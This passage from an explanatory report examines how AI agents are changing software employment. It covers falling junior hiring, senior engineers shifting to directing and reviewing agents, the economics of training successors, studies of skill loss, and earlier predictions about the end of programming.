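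Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result for the same country. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* compared each firm's employment with its earlier path. Relative to that path, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 6 percent lower than at non-adopters after two years, and 11 percent lower by late 2025. The entire gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. The shortfall was 25 percent in exposed occupations and 7 percent in others.

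The central bank's data covers a longer period, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because the gap was already 6 percent after two years. Chatbot use by individual workers is also a different measure from a firm's report that it uses AI, and the effect may be hard to see in data that combines small and large firms. Bonin and colleagues found that overall Danish employment had hardly changed, and attributed only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to firms adopting AI.

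They found no effect at larger firms, which doesn't contradict Raymond and Dillon, who also found no detectable change in total technical headcount at large companies. Hiring can fall a lot before the size of a large workforce changes noticeably.

Surveys of managers can miss a drop in hiring that is small relative to the whole firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. But at a firm with 8,000 employees, 16 fewer technical hires in a quarter amount to about 0.2 percent of the workforce, and an executive could reasonably call that no effect.

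The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* reports no significant effect of AI adoption on job postings so far. The bank's economists say that some groups of workers may still be struggling because of AI, and that firms may be advertising other jobs instead. For example, a company that replaces ten ads for junior developers with ten for salespeople still posts the same number of ads.

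### Why research designs disagree

Raymond and Dillon tried two simpler comparisons on their own data to show how easily a common method can go wrong. The first compared each firm before and after it bought Copilot. Technical hiring appeared to fall by 5.1 percent, but technical headcount appeared to rise by 1.8 percent. The second compared eventual buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release, and hiring fell by 10.1 percent while headcount rose by 6.7 percent. Researchers would conclude that AI destroys jobs or creates them depending on whether they measured hiring or headcount. But both results partly reflect the 2021 boom, when the future buyers hired many people and then mostly kept them.

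Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study what happens to labor demand when firms in 41 countries adopt AI. They separate the effect of higher productivity, which can raise demand for all of a firm's workers, from changes in the tasks that each type of worker does. Chandar is also one of the authors of the Stanford payroll study. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the paper discusses four problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters:

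- **Choice.** Firms decide for themselves whether to adopt AI, and growing firms may be more likely to do so.
- **Measurement.** A firm that has bought no AI tools may employ developers who use ChatGPT every day on their own accounts. Such a firm counts as a non-adopter, which makes AI's effect look smaller than it is.
- **Anticipation.** A firm may stop hiring juniors a year before it buys an AI tool because it expects to need fewer of them. Comparing the months before and after the purchase misses that cut.
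- **Effects on other firms.** If adopters take customers from their competitors, those competitors may shrink, and the comparison will make AI look better for jobs than it is overall.

The contract-review method deals with the first problem best. It handles the others less completely, and it says little about the fourth.

In September, Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reported that senior employment at companies adopting AI had grown 6.7 percent over five years, while junior employment had fallen 3 percent. The split matches the other evidence on seniority, but the five years began before ChatGPT's release, so the figures alone don't show what AI caused.

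Studies based on exposure scores have a different weakness, because they infer AI use from the kind of work people do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of US workers and found that exposure scores explain only part of the difference in AI use between occupations. Within most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. If many people in an exposed occupation don't use AI, the occupation's average will understate the effect on those who do. If exposed occupations also share some other disadvantage, such as dependence on cheap borrowing, comparing them with other occupations can overstate AI's effect. The scores may also go out of date, since Wang and colleagues found that firms are rewriting jobs.

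Even a perfect comparison of firms wouldn't show what happened to the junior developers who weren't hired. Some of the graduates that Copilot buyers didn't hire may have found software jobs at smaller companies or firms that adopted AI later. Others may have become infrastructure engineers or left the field. Raymond and Dillon measured the drop in hiring at certain firms, and they caution that the loss of junior jobs across the market could be smaller or larger.

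## How is the work of senior engineers changing?

Experienced developers have mostly kept their jobs, but they spend less of the week writing code and more of it directing AI agents and checking their work. Employers have also become choosier about whom they hire into senior positions. The usual explanation for why seniors have kept their jobs is that they have judgment AI lacks. This fits the job market of the past few years fairly well, but AI systems are now taking on some of the work that used to require that judgment.

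### Employment, pay and hiring standards

In the Stanford payroll data, employment of developers over 35 has grown since late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described employment of experienced workers across all occupations highly exposed to AI as stable in late 2025.

There is less evidence on senior developers' pay, because official wage figures combine every career level. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth declined 6.7 percent in the occupations that used AI most, relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners. The median developer earns more than two and a half times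 the national median, so most developers are probably closer to the top earners. This is weak evidence that AI hasn't held down developers' pay, and it doesn't separate senior developers from junior ones.

Hiring standards have risen for senior developers. Raymond and Dillon looked at firms three to four quarters after the contract reviews that led some of them to buy GitHub Copilot. The firms hired about as many experienced engineers as before, but the new hires had about 1.3 more years of experience on average and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's or doctoral degree. They hired fewer junior engineers, but the ones they hired had much the same education and experience as before.

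Outside hires into experienced roles fell by about 13 percent, while the number of positions that firms filled from their own staff didn't change. If a firm normally fills 100 senior positions, 70 of them from outside, a 13 percent fall in outside hires leaves it filling about 91. The study detected no change in the total, but a small fall is possible. An engineer who already knew the firm's systems was in a better position than an equally skilled outside applicant.

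### Directing agents and checking their work

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, compares AI agents to the automation that spread through safety-critical industries around 1980. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) draws on research from that period, which found that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

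A senior engineer at a company that sells booking software to hotels might start her day by writing a page that describes a new refund rule, including which existing bookings it must not affect, and giving it to an AI agent. She asks a second agent to find out why the calendar loads slowly and a third to replace an outdated component. While they work, she reads the changes that agents finished overnight. One passes every test but rounds refunds in a way that the hotels' accountants will reject, so she sends it back. After lunch she argues with a product manager about whether hotels need the new rule at all. Over the day she writes almost no code and instead decides what the agents should build and checks their work.

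Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Some of that time probably overlaps with other work.

An engineer's output now depends heavily on how fast they can check code. Suppose the engineer at the booking company has three hours a day for reviews and needs half an hour for each change. She can check six changes a day. If her agents produce twelve, she has to spend half as long on each, leave half unread, or give some of the checking to another AI system. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output ended up with more changes that no human had read and far more automated review.

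### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed account of a workplace built around agents is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The company's researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, counts of each job's output, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. They published charts and totals but not the underlying data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

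Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. In other departments, the junior share of hires stayed at about a quarter, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on the Korean programming forum PyTorchKR.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, points out that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that its technical hiring kept growing. If a company made 100 technical hires, 27 percent of them junior, and then 300, 9 percent of them junior, it would hire 27 juniors both times. The percentages therefore show that growth at Anthropic went mostly to experienced people, but don't show how many fewer juniors it hired, if any.

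Managers began discussing a drop in demand for juniors in January 2026, after the teams that used Claude most found they could leave more coding and bug-finding to it. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior positions a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Most managers did not report this, even at one of the companies that uses AI most. The comparison also starts almost a year before these discussions, so AI may not explain the whole change.

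By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 hours in the research organization. Wilmers and colleagues counted only agents that employees directed themselves and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. An engineer who keeps six agents running all week reaches a ratio of six to one even if the results are poor. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but apparently includes shorter ones.

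Engineers also made about five times as many commits in mid-2026 as in December 2025. To separate AI's effect from the company's growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not. The adopters then added much more code. Engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written code as often as code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The researchers caution that the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and that more code isn't necessarily better code. Commits are also an early step in making software, and on GitHub the gains shrank a great deal between commits and releases.

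The study identifies human attention as the main limit on what agents can produce. The researchers estimated how long it would take to read everything an employee's agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
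| Engineering and research | 424 |

At that reading speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of the output is probably intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, so the table doesn't show how much checking goes undone. But engineers still have to choose what to read, and that choice depends on knowing where an error would do the most damage.

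According to PyTorchKR, agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), instead attributes 80 percent of delays to waiting for a person, which is a smaller amount of waiting. Agents are also bad at signaling urgency. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger.

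Engineers respond by building tools to manage the agents, such as dashboards, instructions that agents can reuse, and agents that check other agents' work. The researchers call this "meta-work". Its share of employees' chats with Claude rose from 10 to 22 percent in a year, based on a sample of 2,000 chat summaries classified by a program. Some press accounts reported this as 22 percent of employees' time, which the method can't measure. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, perhaps because more of the remaining work is deciding what to do.

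The researchers also had a program read interviewers' scorecards for people Anthropic had hired since 2024. Over time, interviewers put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and the ability to write code.

### How far the Anthropic findings apply elsewhere

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) summarizes outside researchers' objections to Anthropic's report, which the Guardian published on October 23, 2026. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares and had no independent audit. The Guardian had reported that Anthropic might list on the stock market as early as November. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to hire fewer beginners while shifting software development to AI.

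Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, said that job markets exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT appeared, and that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He was talking about the wider labor market, and neither point explains why Anthropic's managers changed their hiring in 2026. The decline he described began before ChatGPT, and Anthropic tripled in size, so it wasn't looking for an excuse to lay people off.

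Posada's objection is stronger. Anthropic sells agents to employers, and a study that credits agents with a fivefold rise in commits is good advertising. But the study also includes findings that don't help sales, such as how much agent output nobody has time to read. Raymond and Dillon's data, which don't come from Anthropic, also show large firms moving away from junior coders. The direction of the change is therefore credible, but its size probably doesn't carry over to other companies, because Anthropic's staff build the tool they use and the company can probably attract as many experienced applicants as it wants.

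Other companies describe milder changes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for which three of the same researchers interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude, describes reduced hiring but few layoffs. A Chinese account of the study, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), reports that two-thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, nine had cut outsourcing, including for software development, and only two had abolished positions and laid people off. All of these companies are Anthropic customers, so they probably use AI more than most firms do. In the four-country survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment.

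Some interviewees described extra work for the people who check AI output. Staff at one company talked about "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that a colleague produces in seconds and someone else has to spend ten minutes or more deciphering. One executive called a mediocre engineer with AI a public menace. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, but only 7 percent directly helped employees and 1 percent gave them more rest.

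There is little evidence on job satisfaction or loss of skill. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and interviewed 53, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Some were happy to concentrate on results, while others missed writing code. Anthropic also reported that colleagues asked each other fewer questions because they asked Claude first, and one engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often. Many worried that their skills would fade. The study also used usage records but didn't test anyone's skills, so it doesn't show whether they had faded. Loss of skill would matter for checking code as well as writing it, because the engineer who caught the rounding error in the refunds knew what correct code looks like from having written it.

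### Does judgment protect senior engineers?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the magazine Reason that the company hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments. Claude now does much of that work, so a researcher can do more with one good idea and is therefore more valuable.

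Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, has argued that human direction matters most on the most complex tasks because Claude struggles most with them. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported this in January and noted that the technology was improving quickly and that Anthropic had a commercial interest in its image. By July, McCrory was still arguing that complex work depends on people who direct AI systems and catch their errors. Fortune (2026) reported his finding that there is no job in the O*NET database for which Claude handles every task. Employers may still need fewer people for a job that AI handles only in part.

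The tasks that count as complex also change quickly, so expertise in a hard specialty can lose part of its value within months. Performance engineers make programs run faster on particular hardware, and they need detailed knowledge of both. Since early 2024, Anthropic has tested applicants for these jobs with a take-home exercise in speeding up code for a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 people have completed it. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, did better than most human applicants within the same time limit. Each new model has forced the team to redesign the test. An Anthropic employee told Wilmers and colleagues that AI's help for performance engineers changed what the company was looking for "basically overnight".

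In METR's pilot, people worked much faster with Claude Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6, which points the same way. The participants had to decide what to try as well as write the code, so the newer model may have helped with both, though the result doesn't show how much it helped with each.

Both tests leave out much of what senior engineers do. Each has a single number to improve, so nobody has to decide what the goal should be. Each lasts hours, so the score doesn't reflect problems a design would cause two years later. The applicants work alone on a problem with clear boundaries, and they don't have to persuade another team to change its plans or remember a promise to a customer. In the booking example, an agent might have beaten the engineer at making the calendar load faster, but a speed test would not have shown whether hotels needed the refund rule. The tests are therefore a poor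 measure of the whole job, but they don't show that AI does the omitted work badly.

Judgment is also distinct from years of experience. Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, has stopped giving applicants coding interviews because Claude is now better at such exercises. *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) argues that this creates an opportunity for junior engineers, because impact depends less on years of accumulated knowledge about particular programming tools. He is one manager at a company whose junior share of technical hires fell to 9 percent, so his optimism doesn't describe its hiring as a whole. But his argument fits the change in the interviewers' scorecards, and it implies that senior engineers whose main advantage is knowing a programming framework well have less protection than those who know the customers or a system's history.

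Raymond and Dillon found the opposite preference among firms that had the chance to buy Copilot, which chose engineers with more experience and more degrees. Both findings can be right. The firms they studied were long established and probably had a lot of old code that only long-serving staff understood. Their data also end before agents became common, whereas at Anthropic agents had taken over much more of the coding.

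Firms might need fewer senior engineers even if AI never matched their judgment. Suppose ten seniors each check ten changes a day. If AI reviewers become reliable enough to approve the simpler half alone, five seniors can check the rest, and the firm needs all ten only if it makes twice as many changes. Seniors are valuable now partly because their attention is scarce, and firms have a strong incentive to reduce that scarcity. Anthropic's engineers already use agents to sort other agents' requests and review those agents' output.

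## Where will senior engineers come from if firms hire fewer juniors?

Today's senior engineers learned most of what they know in junior jobs. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, there will eventually be fewer seniors, though not soon, because careers last for decades. This would cause a shortage only if firms still want as many seniors as before and people have no other way to learn the work.

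### Why firms prefer to let others do the training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful anywhere, because a competitor can hire the trained worker without having paid for the training.

In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that professional firms paid for training by giving beginners simple work that earned money while they learned. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which more than covered the associate's salary. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to find the money for training elsewhere.

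The same thing can happen at a software firm. Suppose a junior developer costs $200,000 a year, including the senior's teaching time, and does small fixes and tests worth $200,000. Training the junior then costs the firm nothing overall. If AI can do $80,000 worth of those tasks almost for free, the firm loses $80,000 a year on the junior, or $400,000 over five years.

By then the engineer can do $350,000 worth of work a year. To recover its $400,000 over the next five years, the firm can spend at most $270,000 a year on the engineer. A competitor that trained nobody can offer $300,000 and still make $50,000 a year, so the engineer leaves. Each firm does best by hiring engineers trained elsewhere, but if every firm does that, nobody gets trained.

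Knowledge of a firm's own systems reduces this problem. If $60,000 of the engineer's $350,000 comes from knowing this firm's code, a competitor would at first get only $290,000 worth of work. The firm can then keep the engineer for about $290,000 and recover its costs in just under seven years.

### When training still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the conditions under which training continues despite AI. In their model, juniors have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the firm stretches the training out and keeps the value of their work in the meantime.

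AI raises the skill a junior needs before their work is worth paying for, but it also raises how much a fully trained person can produce. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects. Training is certain to remain worthwhile if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

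A simplified version of the model, with unpaid juniors and free teaching, shows where e comes from:

1. A junior who can produce x dollars of work a year could leave at any time and earn x elsewhere. A fully trained engineer produces X.
2. The junior stays only if the teaching still to come is worth waiting for. With an interest rate of r, the slowest teaching that keeps the junior from leaving makes x grow at the rate r each year.
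3. Going from a starting level x₀ to X therefore takes ln(X/x₀)/r years. Because x grows exactly as fast as interest discounts it, each year's output is worth x₀ in today's money. The firm's total gain is x₀ × ln(X/x₀)/r.
4. This gain is largest when X/x₀ = e. If the junior starts at a lower level, each year's work is worth too little, and if the junior starts higher, training ends too soon.

If the ratio is above e, AI's floor lies below the firm's preferred starting level and costs the firm nothing. With an interest rate of 20 percent, the formula gives:

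| | Starting output | Trained output | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $74,000 | $200,000 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| AI raises the floor | $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.4 years | $216,000 |
| AI raises the floor and the ceiling | $150,000 | $400,000 | 4.9 years | $736,000 |

If teaching actually cost the firm $300,000 in seniors' time, training would be profitable before AI, unprofitable if only the floor rose, and very profitable if the ceiling rose too. In that last case the ratio is 2.67, slightly below e, so training can be profitable even when the ratio is below e. The model is hard to apply because a firm would have to know how much its best engineers produce with AI and how much AI would produce alone.

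### Fewer places with the best mentors

Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) shows how training can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice ends up with the skill of the expert they worked for.

Each expert runs a project with N units of routine work. Machines do I of these units and novices do the other N − I. Because the best experts each train several novices, their skill spreads, and output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ from one period to the next. The exponent θ is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

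If AI takes over another Δ units of routine work, output rises at once because machines do these tasks better than novices. The novices no longer needed move to less skilled experts, who can now start projects of their own. But those novices learn less and later become weaker mentors, so growth slows to a factor of (N − I − Δ)^θ.

Ide's illustration sets N to 2.7, I to 1, θ to 0.5 and Δ to 0.5. Output jumps by 68 percent when AI arrives, but growth falls from 30 to 10 percent per period. Three periods later, output is just below the level it would have reached without AI, and the gap keeps widening. The interest rate in the example suggests that a period lasts about ten years, so output would fall behind after about thirty years. The numbers are illustrative, so this is not a prediction.

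In the model, the best experts take on too few novices because novices can't pay them enough to be taken on. Novices can't borrow against future earnings, and their wages can't fall below zero. The model fits junior bankers working 100-hour weeks better than American junior developers, who could accept much lower pay before reaching that limit.

The evidence that mentors matter is stronger. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, which is the problem Becker described.

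Ide also says AI would improve training if it saved experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing would not harm training. Ide thinks the evidence so far points toward fewer training places with the best mentors, but there are no systematic data on where the displaced juniors went, only anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms.

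### How quickly the supply would shrink

Hiring fewer juniors takes years to affect the number of seniors. In a hypothetical country where 100 people become software developers every year and each works for 30 years, the first five as a junior, there are 500 juniors and 2,500 seniors. If firms cut hiring to 60 beginners a year and keep it there, the number of seniors doesn't start to fall for five years.

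| Years after the cut | Juniors | Seniors | Change in seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2,500 | none |
| 5 | 300 | 2,500 | none |
| 10 | 300 | 2,300 | −8% |
| 20 | 300 | 1,900 | −24% |
| 30 | 300 | 1,500 | −40% |

For the first five years, the people becoming seniors are those hired before the cut, so a manager looking at the number of seniors would see no change. From year six, only 60 juniors become seniors each year to replace the 100 who retire, so the country loses 40 seniors a year.

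The example assumes that nobody leaves early, enters in mid-career or moves from abroad. Early departures would make the number of seniors fall faster. If careers lasted only 20 years, the number would start at 1,500 and fall by 13 percent after ten years and 40 percent after twenty. Mid-career entry would slow the fall. If 20 experienced people a year moved in from other occupations, the number would be down 12 percent after twenty years instead of 24.

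The 40 percent cut matches the fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon estimated at some large firms, but it is probably too large for a whole country. It might also be temporary. If hiring returned to 100 beginners a year after five years, the number of seniors would still fall by 8 percent and stay at that level for two decades, until the smaller groups of beginners retired. Firms could close that gap sooner only by hiring more than 100 a year for a while.

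Having fewer senior engineers would cause a shortage only if they couldn't keep up with the work. If each senior became 1.4 percent more productive every year, 1,900 of them could do the work of the original 2,500 after twenty years. If the amount of senior work also grew by 3 percent a year, productivity would have to grow by about 4.4 percent a year. Both rates are well within what AI might deliver, but nobody knows how fast demand for senior work will grow.

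### What people learn when AI does the work

The number of juniors hired matters less if they learn poorly. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 developers had to use a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use AI while the rest coded by hand, and then everyone took a quiz on the library.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellows program released the study. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though some summaries say 17 percent. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not significant. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which matters because a junior who can't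 find errors can't supervise an AI agent.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular view that the trial proves AI makes people slower and dumber. That caution is reasonable because the trial covered only one library, while developers at work have months to return to a subject. Screen recordings suggested that people who stayed engaged with the problem retained more than those who handed it to the AI, but participants chose how to use the tool, so engagement may not explain the difference.

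Whether AI harms learning seems to depend on what it is asked to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which about a thousand high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Students who could get direct answers did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without it. Those who got only hints did 127 percent better in practice and did not score detectably lower on the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI, mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that these studies are too small and too specific to show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

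Experienced workers may lose skill too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a medical study of endoscopists who began using AI to help find precancerous growths. After they began using AI, their detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If engineers lost skill in a similar way, firms could run short of people able to check code even if the number of seniors didn't fall.

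Interviews give more detail about daily learning, though they can't show how common any experience is. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) recruited 14 people in South Korea through their own contacts and interviewed them in March 2026. Six were engineers with at least six years of experience. The other eight were students or recent graduates who had not started their careers, so the study gives more evidence about universities than about learning on the job.

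Most of the senior engineers said they now did the small tasks they would once have given to a junior. A startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025, saw no effect on output, and could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70). Yet he had learned the trade by doing this kind of simple work. An engineer at a large company disagreed and said juniors there still did much the same work, now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs protect beginners at large companies, but one interview is weak evidence.

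The students described pressure to use AI in their courses. One had wanted to do the assignments alone, but everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. The same student took two related courses, one with assignments that AI could do and one without, and felt they had learned much more in the second. They got equal grades in both, so an employer reading the transcript would see no difference.

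Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers already employed in Brazil. Participants mostly used AI for tasks whose results they could check, such as page layouts and tests, and avoided it for business rules and system design. One participant did let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client found an error, and the team had to undo the work.

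Most of the Brazilian juniors said that learning with AI was shallower. Twelve of the 13 also said that the questions they took to senior colleagues had changed, from how to write something to whether it fit the company's rules. Those are better questions, but mentors used to learn from the simple ones what a beginner didn't understand, and may now have to ask. Nearly all the participants said AI creates dependence, and nearly all denied being dependent themselves, which is a good reason not to rely on their accounts of how much they are learning.

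### Attempts to rebuild the junior job

Some employers are hiring more beginners. *A proposal* (2026), a November blog post about hiring junior engineers, reports that Shopify expanded its internship program from about 100 people a year to over 1,000 and that Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. Together these programs would take about 2,100 people, or 2 percent of the openings that BLS projects each year for American developers and testers. Internships last only months, and their effect on the supply of senior engineers depends on how many interns get permanent jobs.

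Another explanation in the post for the fall in junior hiring is that firms can't tell which beginners will be good, because the old coding interview tests skills that agents now have. If this explains much of the fall, better selection could bring back some of the jobs. Canva and Meta have introduced interviews in which applicants use AI. The post proposes having applicants question an AI system that plays a customer, then build what the customer needs. Firms also have a financial reason to find good juniors, who cost less than seniors.

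Other firms are changing what new hires do. A senior engineer in Yu and Moon's study described a team that starts each newcomer on a tiny change, such as adding a missing period to a page, which the newcomer takes through review and release. The tasks then get larger, until the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it without instructions. The first task is still useful even though AI could do it in seconds, because it teaches the newcomer how the team works.

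Firms may also need to teach developers to use AI. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that seniority did not reliably predict how well developers worked with AI tools, and it recommends teaching this skill during onboarding. A beginner who is good with the tools could therefore be useful sooner. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey in which 35 percent of entry-level job postings asked for AI skills.

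None of this fully removes firms' incentive to let others pay for training. Governments can share the cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90 percent of wages during some certified training. Firms can also shift the cost to trainees by asking them to accept lower pay for some years afterward. Universities could teach more of what juniors used to learn at work, so that graduates start with skills beyond what AI can do. But the case of the students in South Korea suggests that universities have yet to solve the problem of AI in their own courses.

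### Other routes, and AI that does senior work

People can also become senior engineers without starting as junior developers. Firms still hire juniors into infrastructure and cybersecurity jobs, and some of them may later move into software design. Agents also let an accountant or a product manager build working software and learn from it. Someone who enters this way knows the customer's problem well but may never have repaired a large system that failed overnight. There is little evidence yet on how many make the full transition to senior engineer.

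AI could also be a better teacher than a busy senior colleague. It answers at any hour, and several of the Brazilian juniors preferred asking it to asking a person. The experiments suggest that learning from AI works when the tool explains or gives hints. But at work, a junior with a deadline has a strong incentive to ask for the finished code instead.

The strongest reason to doubt a shortage is that AI may take over senior work before the supply of seniors falls very far. In the example above, the number of seniors is only 8 percent lower after ten years. AI already does some design and review, and *The Capability Transfer* argues that seniors whose work trains a firm's AI systems are helping to automate their own tasks. A serious shortage would require AI to spend perhaps fifteen or twenty years able to replace juniors but not many seniors, which would be surprising given how fast the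 tools have improved.

Firms have to decide how many juniors to train before they know whether AI agents will still need experienced people to direct them. If becoming a senior takes five years, the new seniors of 2036 have to start by 2031. A firm that trains nobody until then, and turns out to need seniors, will have to hire them from competitors, who may not have trained anyone either.

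## How did earlier predictions about programmers turn out?

People have predicted the end of programming as a job since the 1950s, and most were wrong about the number of jobs. Many correctly predicted that a particular kind of work would shrink, and some were right about one occupation but wrong about a related one.

### Automatic programming in the 1950s and 1960s

Early programmers wrote instructions in codes close to the machine's own. In November 1954, IBM (1954) published plans for FORTRAN, a language that would let scientists write something like ordinary formulas and have the computer translate them. IBM expected it to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half. On a fast computer, less than a quarter of that cost went on analysis and planning, more than a quarter on people who coded and debugged, about a quarter on machine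 time for debugging, and the remaining quarter on running the finished program.

FORTRAN and similar languages made programming much cheaper, though they didn't eliminate debugging. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If customers had wanted no more software than before, four out of five programmers would have lost their jobs. Instead, the United States went from a few thousand computing jobs in the early 1950s to 100,000 programmers in 1967, when, according to an industry study, employers needed at least 50,000 more immediately. *Software as Labor Process* (Ensmenger and Aspray) describes New York firms so short of staff that they sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison. Some of this growth came from computers becoming cheaper and more common.

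Grace Hopper, who led automatic programming at the computer maker UNIVAC, predicted in 1954 that computers would take over the coder's work first. She distinguished the coder, who turned a plan into machine instructions, from the programmer, who planned the solution. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955), she listed coding as only one of six stages in solving a problem.

But very few people worked only as coders. According to *The Myth of the Coder*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, only 8 of more than 50 participants at a 1954 MIT conference said their organizations separated coders from programmers. A 1959 US Labor Department list of 13 computing occupations didn't include coders in Hopper's sense. Computers did take over much of the coding, but the programmers who had been doing it had plenty of other work.

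Herbert Simon, the future Nobel laureate in economics, went further. In a 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985, he predicted that machines would be technically able to perform every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years. He also wrote that programming as an occupation was more likely to "become extinct" than all-powerful, because computers would program themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes that line in career advice that Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, republished. Simon's dates were badly wrong. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, points out that computers were still far from matching human perception and movement more than 40 years later.

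Simon's economic argument in the same essay has held up better. He reasoned that what machines can do doesn't settle what firms will use them for. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because people end up doing the work where machines have the smallest advantage. The argument doesn't show that the remaining work will pay well or which parts of programming will remain.

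### James Martin and Fred Brooks

In 1981 the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. He had in mind new languages in which a user describes the desired result, such as a list of overdue accounts, without spelling out the steps to produce it. His argument started from the shortage of programmers at the time. In a passage from the preface that Willison (2025) quotes, Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them, but he gave no date.

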